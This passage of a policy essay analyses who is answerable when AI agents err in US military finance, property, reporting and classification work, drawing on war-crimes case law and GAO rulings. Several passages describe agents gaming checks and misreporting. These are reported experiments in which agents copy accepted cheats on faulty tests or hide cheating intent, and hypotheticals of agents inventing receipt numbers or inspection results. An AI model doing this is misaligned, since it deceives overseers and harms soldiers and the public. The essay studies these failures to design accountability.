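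The dissenters have the better argument about the border, since Bemba had already sent investigators across it. But they accepted that the majority's general statements about cost, feasibility and disruption might well be correct. They disagreed with the majority mostly about the evidence and how far appeal judges should defer to a trial court. An armed force can therefore use the majority's test of reasonableness without deciding whether Bemba was guilty.

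### A reasonable measure in a finance office

Suppose the major in the finance office has read the company's report that most wrong payments involve soldiers who share a surname. Checking all 400 of a day's claims, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours. But perhaps only 40 of the claims come from soldiers who share a surname with someone else on the payroll. Checking those would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which one clerk could just about manage in a day.

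If eight of the ten wrong payments each week are in that group, the smaller check is a reasonable choice even though it will miss the other two. An inquiry should not blame the major for those two just because a full check might have caught them. It could blame a major who had read the report and checked nothing. If the clerk notices only 12 of 20 planted errors, the check will catch about five of the eight, and the major must decide again whether that is enough.

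Distance limits a commander's control over software less than it limited Bemba's control over his troops. A major on another continent can suspend an agent as quickly as a clerk in the next room if both have access. The majority's reasoning about remote commanders applies to a major who lacks that access, in which case the inquiry should establish who agreed to leave the major without it.

The four conditions for flawed inquiries are useful when an office asks the company to investigate. Suppose the company looks only at payments to people called Garcia and reports that it has fixed the problem. The major should not answer for that investigation if nobody could have told from the report how narrow it was. The major does not have that excuse if the company disclosed this limit on the report's first page and the contract lets the major demand more.

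### Steps for an agent and who can take them

Most of the measures on the trial judges' list have an equivalent for agents. Testing an agent before use is a little like training troops, and giving it narrow permissions serves the same purpose as keeping soldiers away from civilians. No court has ruled on the steps below.

| Step | Developer | Mission owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Runs general tests and hands over the results | Tries the agent on the office's own past cases and decides whether it is good enough | Suggests difficult cases to include |
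| Narrow permissions | Builds limits that an office can set separately | Decides what the agent may read, change and spend | Reports permissions the agent does not need |
| Sampling | Supplies logs that people can read | Sets the sample size and allows staff time for it | Checks the sample |
| Suspension | Withdraws a faulty version, if it still has access | Decides in advance what will trigger a suspension and who may order it | Stops the agent and says why |
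| Reversal | Finds other acts that the same fault affected | Authorises refunds and corrections | Cancels or corrects individual acts |
| Notice | Warns other offices that use the agent | Tells superiors and the people harmed | Passes on complaints |

Sampling is easy to overrate. If an agent makes errors at random at a rate of p, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one of them is:

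1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 200, as it is for the travel agent, a clerk who checks 20 claims a day has about a one in ten chance of finding an error on any given day. Over a working week of 100 checked claims, the chance is 39 per cent, while ten wrong payments go out. The clerk would have to check about 600 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, assuming he or she recognises every one. Checking a small sample can reveal over some months that an agent is getting worse, but it prevents very few errors. By the same arithmetic, an agent that fails once in 200 cases has about a 60 per cent chance of completing 100 test cases without an error.

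Narrow permissions work even if nobody notices a mistake. If the agent can pay only into an account that the claimant registered earlier, and the system checks the claimant's service number, the agent cannot send Maria Garcia's money to Mario Garcia even if it confuses the names. This is probably the best measure available to the major, and it takes almost no staff time.

Suspending an agent that processes claims makes soldiers wait longer for their money. The Bemba majority allowed commanders to weigh costs and benefits, which is sensible here. A late payment is a nuisance, so one confirmed error might justify only a check on similar payments. But an agent that sends medical records to the wrong people should be suspended after the first error.

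Reversing an error and notifying the people affected go beyond what command responsibility requires. Article 28 refers to submitting the matter to the authorities, but not to telling the victims. An office has a practical reason to tell them, because most soldiers with a missing payment have not noticed yet. Someone also has to tell Mario Garcia before the office takes the money back, because he may have spent it in good faith.

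### When other agents have seen the cheat

Correcting one agent may not be enough if others can read its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

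When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents whose record showed an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A likely reason is that the record still showed them code that passed the faulty test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if the record did not label the cheat as accepted, and 20 per cent of agents cheated in that case. When the record did label it as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite an identical warning.

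Something similar could happen in the finance office if several agents process claims and can read one another's finished work. Suppose a claim arrives without a receipt number, and one agent invents one so that the form passes the automatic check. If a clerk later marks the claim as rejected but leaves it in the shared history, the other agents can still see that an invented number passes the check.

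Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and delivering warnings to the team before the system accepts anything. Removing the rejected cheat from the record might also help, but the experiments didn't test this. An office that removes it should keep a copy that investigators can read and the agents can't, or it will destroy the evidence of its own error.

These results justify caution in a headquarters, but they do not predict how often such cheating will happen there. All the tasks were programming problems, the experimenters planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A mission owner who can choose between models should therefore test them in groups as well as individually.

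### Punishment without anyone to punish

An army punishes a soldier to deter others, to condemn what the soldier did, to repair the harm and to stop the soldier from doing it again. When software is involved, the army can pursue these purposes separately, because some of them do not require a culprit.

Of the purposes of punishment, stopping repetition carries over best to agents. An office can withdraw the agent, correct its instructions or ask the company to retrain the model. Sometimes replacing the agent with a new one may be enough. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. But unlike a soldier, a faulty agent may be running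 in fifty offices at once, and withdrawing it from one leaves it running in the others. A retrained model also needs new tests, since the change may have introduced a different fault.

Harm can also be repaired without a guilty party. The soldier is owed the travel money whether a thief, a clerk or a program misdirected it. People still have to find the affected cases, approve the payments and provide the funds.

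Deterrence is much weaker. It works on people because they expect to lose something they care about, and nobody has shown that an office agent has any such expectation. Vaid tested one line of text saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the cheating agent had been penalised. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent, but the experiment did not separate the reversal from the penalty, so the mention of a penalty may have had no effect. Penalties during training can change what a model does, but Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models under such pressure kept cheating and stopped revealing their intention in their written reasoning.

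Condemnation does not carry over to AI agents at all. An army that condemns a soldier tells him and everyone else that he should have acted differently. Formally deleting an agent would tell the major nothing about the unread report, and might suggest that the army had dealt with the culprit. Deterrence and condemnation therefore have to be directed only at people who had control, had notice and did too little, through the penalties that military and financial law already provide.

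Investigation and reporting make it possible to hold someone answerable. When a soldier commits a crime, the commander can hand the soldier over to a prosecutor. When an agent causes harm, the closest equivalent is to preserve its logs and instructions and give them to someone outside the office. A major who retrains the agent on the day of the error without saving the old version may fix the fault but make it impossible to find out who should have caught it.

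### Naming a safety lead

People in groups often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in teams of AI agents. In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

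The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the programs built by teams caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than those built by one agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to try to fix a harm they had found. Differences in testing, and in finding and fixing harms, accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

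Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having the coders review one another's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more, though the results were uneven on two of the five models. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead combined with a written safety specification from the manager. This combination also did best in a second task, recommending news articles, but left an eight-point gap with one model.

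This supports giving one person in a headquarters the duty to review the whole process and the power to change it. If the clerk checks names, a second clerk checks amounts and the company watches the server, there may be nobody checking whether soldiers get their money. But the evidence is indirect, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, with goals designed to conflict, and every safety lead was an AI agent. Such an agent might catch errors for the finance office, but it can't be held responsible for the ones it misses. The major would still have to appoint a person and give them enough authority and time to find and fix problems, not just take the blame.

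### Inheriting a running agent

Officers change posts every few years, and an agent may keep running under several successive officers. Criminal law has a narrow rule for commanders whose troops committed crimes before they took command.

Amir Kubura became acting commander of a Bosnian army brigade during the war of the 1990s. ICTY prosecutors charged him partly over crimes that its soldiers had committed before he took over. They argued that a commander who learned of a crime and failed to punish it was liable even if he had not been in command when it was committed. The appeal judges rejected this argument by three votes to two in the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), also known as the Hadžihasanović ruling. They found no state practice that supported such liability, and the main treaties referred only to crimes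 that subordinates were committing or were about to commit.

Judges Mohamed Shahabuddeen and David Hunt dissented. Both thought that the lack of earlier cases did not settle the question, and that the existing principle covers a commander who learns that his present subordinates have committed crimes. The ruling leaves a gap when the old commander leaves before hearing of a killing and the new one hears of it but does nothing. In that case, neither may be liable for letting the killers go unpunished.

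The disagreement continued in the 2008 appeal of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander at Srebrenica, where two more ICTY judges, Liu Daqun and Wolfgang Schomburg, argued for departing from the ruling. The court left the ruling in place because the outcome of the appeal did not depend on it. *Unravelling the Confusion Concerning Successor Superior Responsibility in the ICTY Jurisprudence* (2010) describes several three-to-two decisions on the question.

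Suppose a new major takes over the finance office on 1 June. In May the agent sent forty payments to the wrong accounts, and it is still making the same mistake. The ruling suggests that the new major should not answer for failing to stop the May payments, which seems fair. But it does not protect the new major from answering for payments made in June, because the agent now works under the new major's authority. The company's report is in the office files, so the new major has notice of the fault after a reasonable time to read them. The old major remains answerable for the May payments, even after moving to another post.

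The forty soldiers still need their money, and only the new major can now authorise the refunds. An armed force should follow the dissenters and require successors to correct the past errors they find. The majority was deciding whether to extend criminal liability without precedent, a much graver matter than requiring an officer to authorise travel refunds.

A handover should list the agent's permissions, known faults, open complaints and who can switch it off. This works only if someone knows the agent exists. A supply sergeant who built an agent from a template may move to another base and leave it ordering parts every night. If the agent's access expires with the sergeant's account, the orders will stop until someone in the section decides to take it over.

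## The duties that already bind officials doing staff work

American officials already have specific duties when they approve payments, sign for equipment, report to Congress or classify documents. In an inquiry that borrows the tests of command responsibility, a breach of one of these duties could take the place of the crime. The rules on payments go furthest, because they make a named official owe the government the money if a payment is wrong. Auditors have spent decades working out when that official may rely on a computer. Little else in current law comes as close to a doctrine for work delegated to machines.

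### Who repays a wrong payment

Before a government office pays a claim, a certifying official signs a voucher stating the payment and the grounds for it. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes that official responsible for the facts on the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. The official must also repay any improper payment that results from an inaccurate certification. The rule dates from 1941, but most payments by the military departments were exempt from it until 1996.

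This liability is strict, meaning it does not depend on fault. It arises automatically when the improper payment is made, according to *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and Attendance System* (2002), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress. If the major in the finance office certifies the travel claims and the agent sends Maria Garcia's money to Mario Garcia, the major owes the government that amount, regardless of who or what mixed up the names.

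The law allows relief on either of two grounds. The first is that the official relied on official records, did not know the correct information and could not have found it "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The second is that the government took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government received value for it. The second ground does not help the major, because the government got nothing from Mario. In practice, the first ground works like a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed, so the major owes the money unless the record shows that reasonable care would not have caught the error.

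Officials have lost such cases over small sums. In GAO's *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007), a certifying officer at the Defense Logistics Agency sought relief for four improper purchases totaling $402.81. GAO refused because he had not certified them in good faith. In GAO's *U.S. Forest Service* (2004), an officer paid a supplier of firefighting equipment twice, a $5,631.85 mistake. She had certified the second payments from carbon copies of invoices she had already approved. GAO found that she had not taken enough care, even though the payments were for a forest fire emergency.

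GAO's authority to excuse anyone is disputed. The Justice Department concluded in 1991 that relief granted by the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, violated the separation of powers. According to *Certifying Officer Training*, a guide from the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, officials must now petition their own agency. GAO still went on deciding requests, and a separate provision covers officials of the armed forces. Whether the major is excused would therefore probably depend on the Department of Defense. GAO's decisions remain the fullest reasoning available on when it is sensible to rely on a machine.

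### When an official may trust the machine

In 1989 the Treasury asked GAO about software that would correct the addresses on government cheques to earn a postal discount of half a cent per item. The software could automatically change a ZIP code that did not match the rest of the address. It would save millions of dollars a year but would misdirect a few cheques that would otherwise have arrived. For example, if an address had the right street, town and ZIP code but the wrong state, the software might change the ZIP code to fit the wrong state. The Treasury worried about its disbursing officers, who issue the payments that certifying officials approve and are liable in much the same way as those officials.

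GAO's *B-234828* (1989) allowed the software. GAO reasoned that nobody can inspect every payment in an automated system, so the evidence that payments are accurate has to be about the system rather than the individual transaction. Officers could normally expect relief from liability if they showed that the software was generally reliable, that it had worked properly, and that someone had reviewed it at least once a year and after any major change. They would still have to take reasonable care and try to recover improper payments.

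The Treasury also proposed an agreement with the agencies it served to shield its officers from liability. GAO said such an agreement would be void because a statute sets the officers' duties and the parties cannot transfer them. By the same reasoning, the major could not escape liability with a memo making the managers of GenAI.mil answerable for its agents' payments.

A National Science Foundation case closely resembles that of the two Garcias. In 1990 the foundation awarded a contract to the Aerospace Corporation, but a program officer recorded the code of a different firm, the Aerospace Research Corporation. When the invoice came in, an examiner typed the contract number into the payment system, which retrieved the payee's name and address from the stored code. The examiner's screen did not show the address. The certifying officer compared the total with the invoice and approved it, and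 $115,691 went to the wrong company. Nobody noticed until the right company called months later to ask about its money. By then the foundation could not recover the payment, and the other firm later filed for bankruptcy.

GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) relieved the certifying officer of liability. He handled between 3,000 and 4,000 payments a month, and GAO thought examining the file for each one would be an undue burden. He also had no reason to suspect a fault. This seems fair to him, but the public bore the loss unless prosecutors could recover it. NSF fixed its procedure by requiring examiners to compare the name on the invoice with the name in the system.

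The major in the finance office is in a weaker position, because the company reported that the agent confuses soldiers who share a surname. Reasonable diligence clearly includes reading that report. If the major had read it, tested the agent and arranged a check on claims from soldiers with shared surnames, the major would have a good case for relief on the few errors that still got through.

It is less clear whether the travel agent is "generally reliable" in GAO's sense. GAO never set a figure, but it understood that the misdirected cheques would be negligibly few. Ten wrong payments a week, or about 500 a year, are hard to call negligible. The annual review is also too slow for a product whose maker can replace the underlying model overnight. A new model is surely a major change, so GAO's test would require another check, but the office can do one only if the company tells it about the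 replacement.

There is a bigger difference between these older systems and an agent. The 2002 decision concerned airport screeners, who would swipe a card when they started and finished work. Four certifying officers objected that one senior official might approve 1,000 time sheets for people he did not supervise. GAO answered that the screeners' immediate supervisors would approve the hours, since they could see who had turned up. The senior official would only confirm that the data had passed through the automated checks intact, and could rely on the system to do so. GAO added that the type of technology does not change the basic concepts of accountability, and that the agency should give its certifying officers documents showing that the system worked.

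In each of these cases, the software processed facts that a person had supplied, and someone could know whether they were true. An agent can also produce the facts itself. If it invents a receipt number to complete a travel claim, the "official record" the major relies on is the agent's own work, and an automated check for missing numbers won't catch it. To use GAO's approach with agents, an office would need someone who knows that the trip took place to confirm each claim before the agent processes it. The traveller's supervisor could do this in a few seconds. Without that confirmation, the office would have much less reason to trust the automated system.

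### The people and programs behind the voucher

Certifying officials depend on other people's work, so in 2002 Congress authorised the defence secretary to designate "departmental accountable officials", employees or service members who supply information, data or services that a certifying official directly relies on. Unlike the certifying official, they owe money only if the wrong payment resulted from their fault or negligence. Their liability is joint and several, so the government can collect the whole loss from either official. If the science foundation's program officer had worked for the Department of Defense and held such a designation, he might have owed the $115,691.

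An agent now supplies some of that data, but the secretary can't designate software or the company that made it. The secretary could designate the clerk who runs the agent or a sergeant who built it, because operating a program that prepares vouchers is a service in the ordinary sense. Archived Department of Defense rules on purchase cards offer some precedent, since they made the administrators of automated systems responsible for operating and maintaining them. But a designation has to be in writing. If a sergeant builds an agent and nobody in the finance chain hears of it, there will be no designation, and only the certifying official will be answerable.

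Negligence also means different things for different jobs. In GAO's *B-227410* (1987), two military finance officers sought relief after an overpayment on a contract. GAO relieved the deputy because she had reasonably relied on information she could not have known was wrong, and her superior because he had maintained an adequate system of controls. An inquiry could likewise judge the clerk on whether the error was visible on the screen, and the major on whether the office's checks were good enough.

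Forgiving Mario Garcia's debt would also clear the major. The government may waive its claim against a service member who received travel money by mistake if collecting it would be "against equity and good conscience" and not in the country's interest. A military department can waive up to $10,000, but not if there is any sign of fault or bad faith by the recipient. Once it waives the claim, the law treats the payment as valid and credits the accounts of the officials involved. The government would still owe Maria her money, so it would pay twice, and nobody would have a financial reason to ask what went wrong.

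### Property that somebody signed for

The rules on equipment are more lenient. When Army property goes missing, an investigating officer looks for responsibility, negligence, proximate cause and loss (FitzGerald, 2019, *What the FLO needs to know*). Someone who was responsible for a missing item but took due care does not have to pay for it. The Army has usually capped the charge at one month's basic pay.

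There are five kinds of responsibility for property. Commanders have command responsibility for all the property in their unit and cannot delegate it. This rule is about looking after equipment and is unrelated to the doctrine of the same name in international criminal law. Supervisory responsibility comes with a post, whether or not the supervisor signed anything. People take on direct responsibility by signing for an item. Custodial responsibility covers property in storage and usually comes with a supply job. Anyone who has an item for their own exclusive use has personal responsibility for it.

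Suppose the supply sergeant's agent misreads a list and marks a working generator as scrap, and a contractor collects and destroys it. The lieutenant who had signed for the generator had direct responsibility for it but knew nothing about the agent, so was probably not negligent. The sergeant had custodial responsibility and had let the agent submit disposal requests without anyone's approval, which looks like negligence that led directly to the loss. The captain's liability would depend on whether a careful commander would have asked how the section was handling disposals.

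This divides responsibility more usefully than asking who was in charge, because several people can be responsible for the same generator for different reasons, and the investigator has to examine each person's conduct. The separate test for causation also matters. If the captain had skipped last month's inventory, that would have been negligent, but it would not have caused the loss of a generator that was still there when the inventory was due.

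Property is also easier to verify than payments because someone can go and look at it. FitzGerald advises officers to count only items they can physically touch during an inventory, since relying on another person's word is no defence against a finding of negligence. The same presumably applies to relying on an agent. A lieutenant who, without checking the storeroom, signs an inventory that an agent compiled from old records would have little defence if the generator turned out to be missing.

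Neither set of rules covers the 480 oil filters. The supplier delivered what the agent had ordered, so the voucher matches a real debt and the certifying official has done nothing wrong. The filters are all in the storeroom, so no property has been lost. The agent has wasted money and shelf space, but to hold the sergeant answerable, the battalion would have to find some other duty that the sergeant breached.

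### Signing a false report unread

For service members, that duty may come from criminal law. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, punishes dereliction of duty. According to the Department of Defense's list of elements, prosecutors must prove that the accused had certain duties, "knew or reasonably should have known" of them, and failed in them wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces confirmed in *United States v. Blanks* that negligence has been enough since the code began.

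The knowledge test applies to the duty, not the error. A clerk who knows that the job includes comparing names, and skips it, can be guilty without knowing that the agent has confused two people named Garcia. But if no order, regulation or established practice requires anyone to check what an agent produces, there may be no duty to neglect. The maximum penalty for negligent dereliction is three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of pay for three months, according to Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, a law firm's guide to the 2024 Manual for Courts-Martial. If the neglect leads to death or grievous bodily harm, the maximum rises to 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

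Article 107, on false official statements, has a much stricter knowledge requirement. The accused must have known that the statement was false and intended to deceive. The maximum penalty is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge. Joseph L. Jordan's *Article 107 Making False Official Statements* explains that the accused can argue in defence that they genuinely believed the statement, and that prosecutors can try to disprove this with circumstantial evidence.

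Suppose Congress asks how many of a base's 60 barracks have passed a fire inspection, and a lieutenant colonel has an AI agent write the report. The agent finds passing results for 42 barracks, assumes the other 18 passed too, and writes that all 60 did. The colonel signs the report without reading it.

The statement is official and false, but the colonel did not know it was false, so article 107 probably does not apply. It would apply if the colonel had read the report, seen the gap and signed anyway. It would also apply if the colonel had told the agent to invent the results, since article 77 treats a person who causes a crime like one who commits it directly. A dereliction charge is more plausible for failing to read the report, if prosecutors can identify a duty to check it. A civilian official in the colonel's place would not normally face a court-martial. The federal offence of making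 false statements also requires knowledge, so the official's employer would have to deal with carelessness.

A captain who drafted the report and made up 18 inspections would have known it was false, and would have been guilty under article 107. When an agent drafts the report, there may be no one who knows it is false. The report could do the same harm, but the most serious offence anyone could then have committed is negligence.

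One remedy would be a line above the signature that reads, "I have read this report and checked its figures against the inspection records." A colonel who signed that without opening the report would knowingly be making a false statement about their own conduct. People sign such lines out of habit, so the line would work only if somebody occasionally checked whether it was true.

At least one team has used GenAI.mil to write a real report to Congress. In June 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) quoted the words "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Nobody has shown that any of these reports contained errors. Such encouragement would make a dereliction case harder to bring, because an officer could reply that they did their best with the tool they were told to use. But it should not excuse an officer who had time to read the report and didn't.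 If the officer had no time, the better question is why a superior accepted a reporting process that left nobody free to read the report.

### Who may classify a document

Classification rules are unusual because they limit who may decide, as well as how carefully. President Barack Obama's 2009 order on classified information, Executive Order 13526, reserved "original" classification, the first decision that something is secret, to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation. Far more people do "derivative" classification, which means carrying existing markings over into new documents. They must put their name or a personal identifier on the result. An agent that summarises fifty secret messages is doing derivative classification, so a person must put their name or identifier on the summary.

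Under the 2009 order, officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently disclosed secrets or wrongly classified information faced penalties from a reprimand to dismissal. Supervisors also had to withdraw classification authority from anyone who showed a pattern of error. This measure suits software better than most penalties do because it doesn't require blame. An office can withdraw an AI agent's permission to mark documents after a pattern of mistakes.

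In October 2026 the department took a step towards automating original classification decisions as well. A memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg orders a small-scale trial within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all these decisions across the department.

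The quoted phrase could mean that ACME is a library where officials record their decisions and look up earlier ones. The named official would then still decide, and the old rules would fit well enough. It could also mean that ACME proposes a classification and an official approves it with a click. That official would have the same legal responsibility as before, but might understand the decision no better than the colonel understood the barracks report. The department did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the trial would use.

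There are good reasons to change the present system. In a notice to industry, the Air Force complained of high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling but might also produce misclassifications faster. If software wrongly cleared one page in 10,000 of that backlog, the errors would total 14,000 pages. Even an official who understood the rules perfectly could not read enough pages to notice the errors.

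Wallin also raised the possibility that an adversary could work out a secret by combining many documents, each harmless on its own and correctly declassified. An investigator could review every decision and find nobody who had made a bad one.

### A British alternative

The American rules attach duties to a task, such as certifying a voucher, largely regardless of the tool the official uses. The United Kingdom has added duties specific to AI. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for ensuring that their AI meets the ministry's ethical principles, and to consider the risks throughout a system's life.

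This has the advantage that someone has to think about an agent before it does any harm. The directive seems to add less when one soldier's travel money goes missing, since a senior officer who oversees AI for a whole organisation is not closely involved in any single payment. JSP 936 also does not create a personal debt like that of an American certifying official. The two approaches would work well together, because the senior officer could make sure that tests and reviews happen, and the certifying official could refuse to sign until the results arrive.

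### Harms that no rule covers

Most of the American rules exist to protect the government. A certifying official is liable to the Treasury, not to Maria Garcia. The property rules let the Army recover the cost of its generator, and article 107 protects official business from false statements. An agent can do a great deal of harm to other people even if the government loses no money, equipment or secrets.

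Suppose a brigade's personnel section has an agent draft the annual evaluations of 2,000 soldiers from their records. The agent treats a gap in a record as a sign of weak performance, so soldiers who took medical or parental leave get slightly less favorable wording. Their supervisors read the drafts, find nothing false in them and sign. At the next promotion board, thirty soldiers miss promotions they would otherwise have received.

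All thirty still receive the correct pay for their rank, so there is no improper payment, and no property is missing. Each supervisor read and believed what they signed. A dereliction charge would fail too, because the fault shows up only when someone compares hundreds of evaluations, and nobody had the duty to do that.

A soldier can ask a correction board to change an unfair record, but the board corrects one file at a time and does not decide who should have caught the problem. The Privacy Act comes closer to assigning that responsibility, because it requires agencies to keep records accurate enough for fair decisions about people. But a person can win damages under the act only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and the government, not the official, pays. The act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents. Afghan interpreters who needed summaries of their service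 for visa applications could not use it if an AI agent wrote lukewarm ones.

Very small harms escape for a different reason. If a new agent delays 10,000 travel claims by three days each, soldiers wait a combined 30,000 days for reimbursement. No single delay would justify an investigation, and the department would have lost no money.

The 2025 web removal caused harm that is just as hard to value in money. The families of Navajo Code Talkers lost a public account of what their relatives had done. Federal law punishes officials who wilfully destroy records, but that hardly describes someone who ran a careless keyword search and could restore the page. The families at least knew about the removal, because the pages were public and reporters noticed they were gone. The thirty soldiers, by contrast, would first have to find out that an agent had written their evaluations.

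## What developers and contractors answer for

The thirty soldiers who missed promotions might reasonably blame whoever built the agent that wrote their evaluations. The builder could be a technology company, a defence contractor, an Air Force programming team or a sergeant in the personnel section, and American law treats these builders very differently. A soldier injured by a faulty agent might have a case against a company but not against a sergeant who made the same mistake.

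### Four kinds of developer

The armed forces have their own software teams, whose government employees and service members do much the same work as the integrators that connect models to military systems. These teams are separate from model makers such as OpenAI and from the service members who work from templates.

| Developer | What it can change after delivery | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
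| Model maker | The model, if it hosts the model or the government accepts a new version | The office's instructions, permissions and data |
| Integrator | Connections, automatic checks and logging, while its contract and access last | How the model was trained |
| In-house team | Much the same as an integrator, without having to renegotiate a contract | How a commercial model was trained |
| Service member with a template | The agent's instructions and the tools it uses, within the platform's limits | The model and the platform |

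Suppose the evaluation agent marks soldiers down because its model learned that gaps in a work record are a bad sign. The model maker could retrain the model but might not for one customer. An integrator or in-house team could use ordinary software to label medical and parental leave before the model processes the record. A sergeant could add an instruction to ignore leave, then test whether it works.

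Developers also know different amounts about the model. In October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, sent its buyers guidance on AI purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes an attachment saying that more information is generally available "from sources closer to the original LLM developer". An office that buys from an integrator may therefore get good test results for the connections but very little information about the model.

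The department itself can become a developer when it replaces the model its agents run on. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Whoever orders such a switch changes every agent that ran on the old model, and should be responsible for having those agents retested.

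### A rule about code and an agent that acts

The Department of War's clearest statement about developers is in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. Developers and development teams "remain fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code they generate or modify using AI. They must treat such code as unverified input and review it as they would code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

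The rule on accountability probably does not cover the 480 oil filters, because it applies to code and an order for parts is not code. If an integrator used AI to write the faulty catalogue connection, the integrator's team would be accountable for how that connection functions. If the code was sound and the model misread "40", the rule would not apply.

The line is less clear than this suggests, because agents often act by writing code. An AI agent that handles travel but cannot open a spreadsheet may write a short program to read it and run the program seconds later. That program is AI-generated code, so under the instruction someone should review it before it runs, but in practice nobody will. Either many agents break the instruction every day, or it was written with only programmers in mind. The instruction does not define "developer", and its definition of software as instructions that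 cause a computer to perform an operation arguably covers the sergeant's paragraph of plain English too.

A separate paragraph does cover how an agent behaves. It requires the Army, Navy and other components to assess the risks of each "AI-enabled capability", set measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. This is close to what a careful major would do for the travel agent. But the duty falls on the component, so a developer could comply with the rule on code while nobody monitored the payments. The Army also seems unlikely to set benchmarks for each of the hundreds of thousands of agents its people and others have built.

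The instruction sets no penalties of its own and names no body that developers must explain themselves to. A superior can discipline an Air Force programmer who ignores it, but a contractor's programmer has to meet its requirements only if the contract includes them.

The record-keeping rule also may not cover the model an agent runs on, because it applies to models that helped to write or test software. An investigator asking why the agent confused two Garcias needs to know which model was running that Friday.

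### NSPM-11 and the vendor's off switch

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, forbids the national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. This could make them answerable for an AI agent that sends out medical records, but not for one that buys too many filters. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

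In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, former Pentagon official Horowitz thinks the memo's language on accountability largely continues the Biden policy it replaced, and would be meaningful if the administration took it seriously. EPIC dismisses the memo's passage on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

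The memorandum is stricter about vendors. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen traces this requirement to the department's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

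There is a good argument that this moves accountability to the government along with control. A company that hosts the travel agent could once shut it down or replace its model overnight. If the company loses that power, it can no longer stop a wrong payment, and blaming it for failing to do so would be unfair. Whoever in government can suspend the agent or refuse an update should answer for leaving it running.

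Even when the company no longer controls a deployed model, the department can reject updates but usually can't write the ones needed to repair it. The company still controlled the product's design, chose how to train and test the model, and may be the only party that knows about faults other customers have found.

The second argument limits the first but does not refute it. The government should answer for failing to stop an agent that only the government can stop, but the company should still answer for faults it built in and warnings it withheld. It is also unclear which official would answer for the government, because NSPM-11 does not specify who approves changes. If the approving official works in a central office, the major may have no more control than before.

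The wording also leaves it unclear whether government approval would allow a company to disable a system or only to modify it. Nguyen reads the clause as allowing both. If the company discovers on a Friday night that its agent is sending medical records from fifty offices to strangers, it needs permission to act and someone it can reach by phone at that hour.

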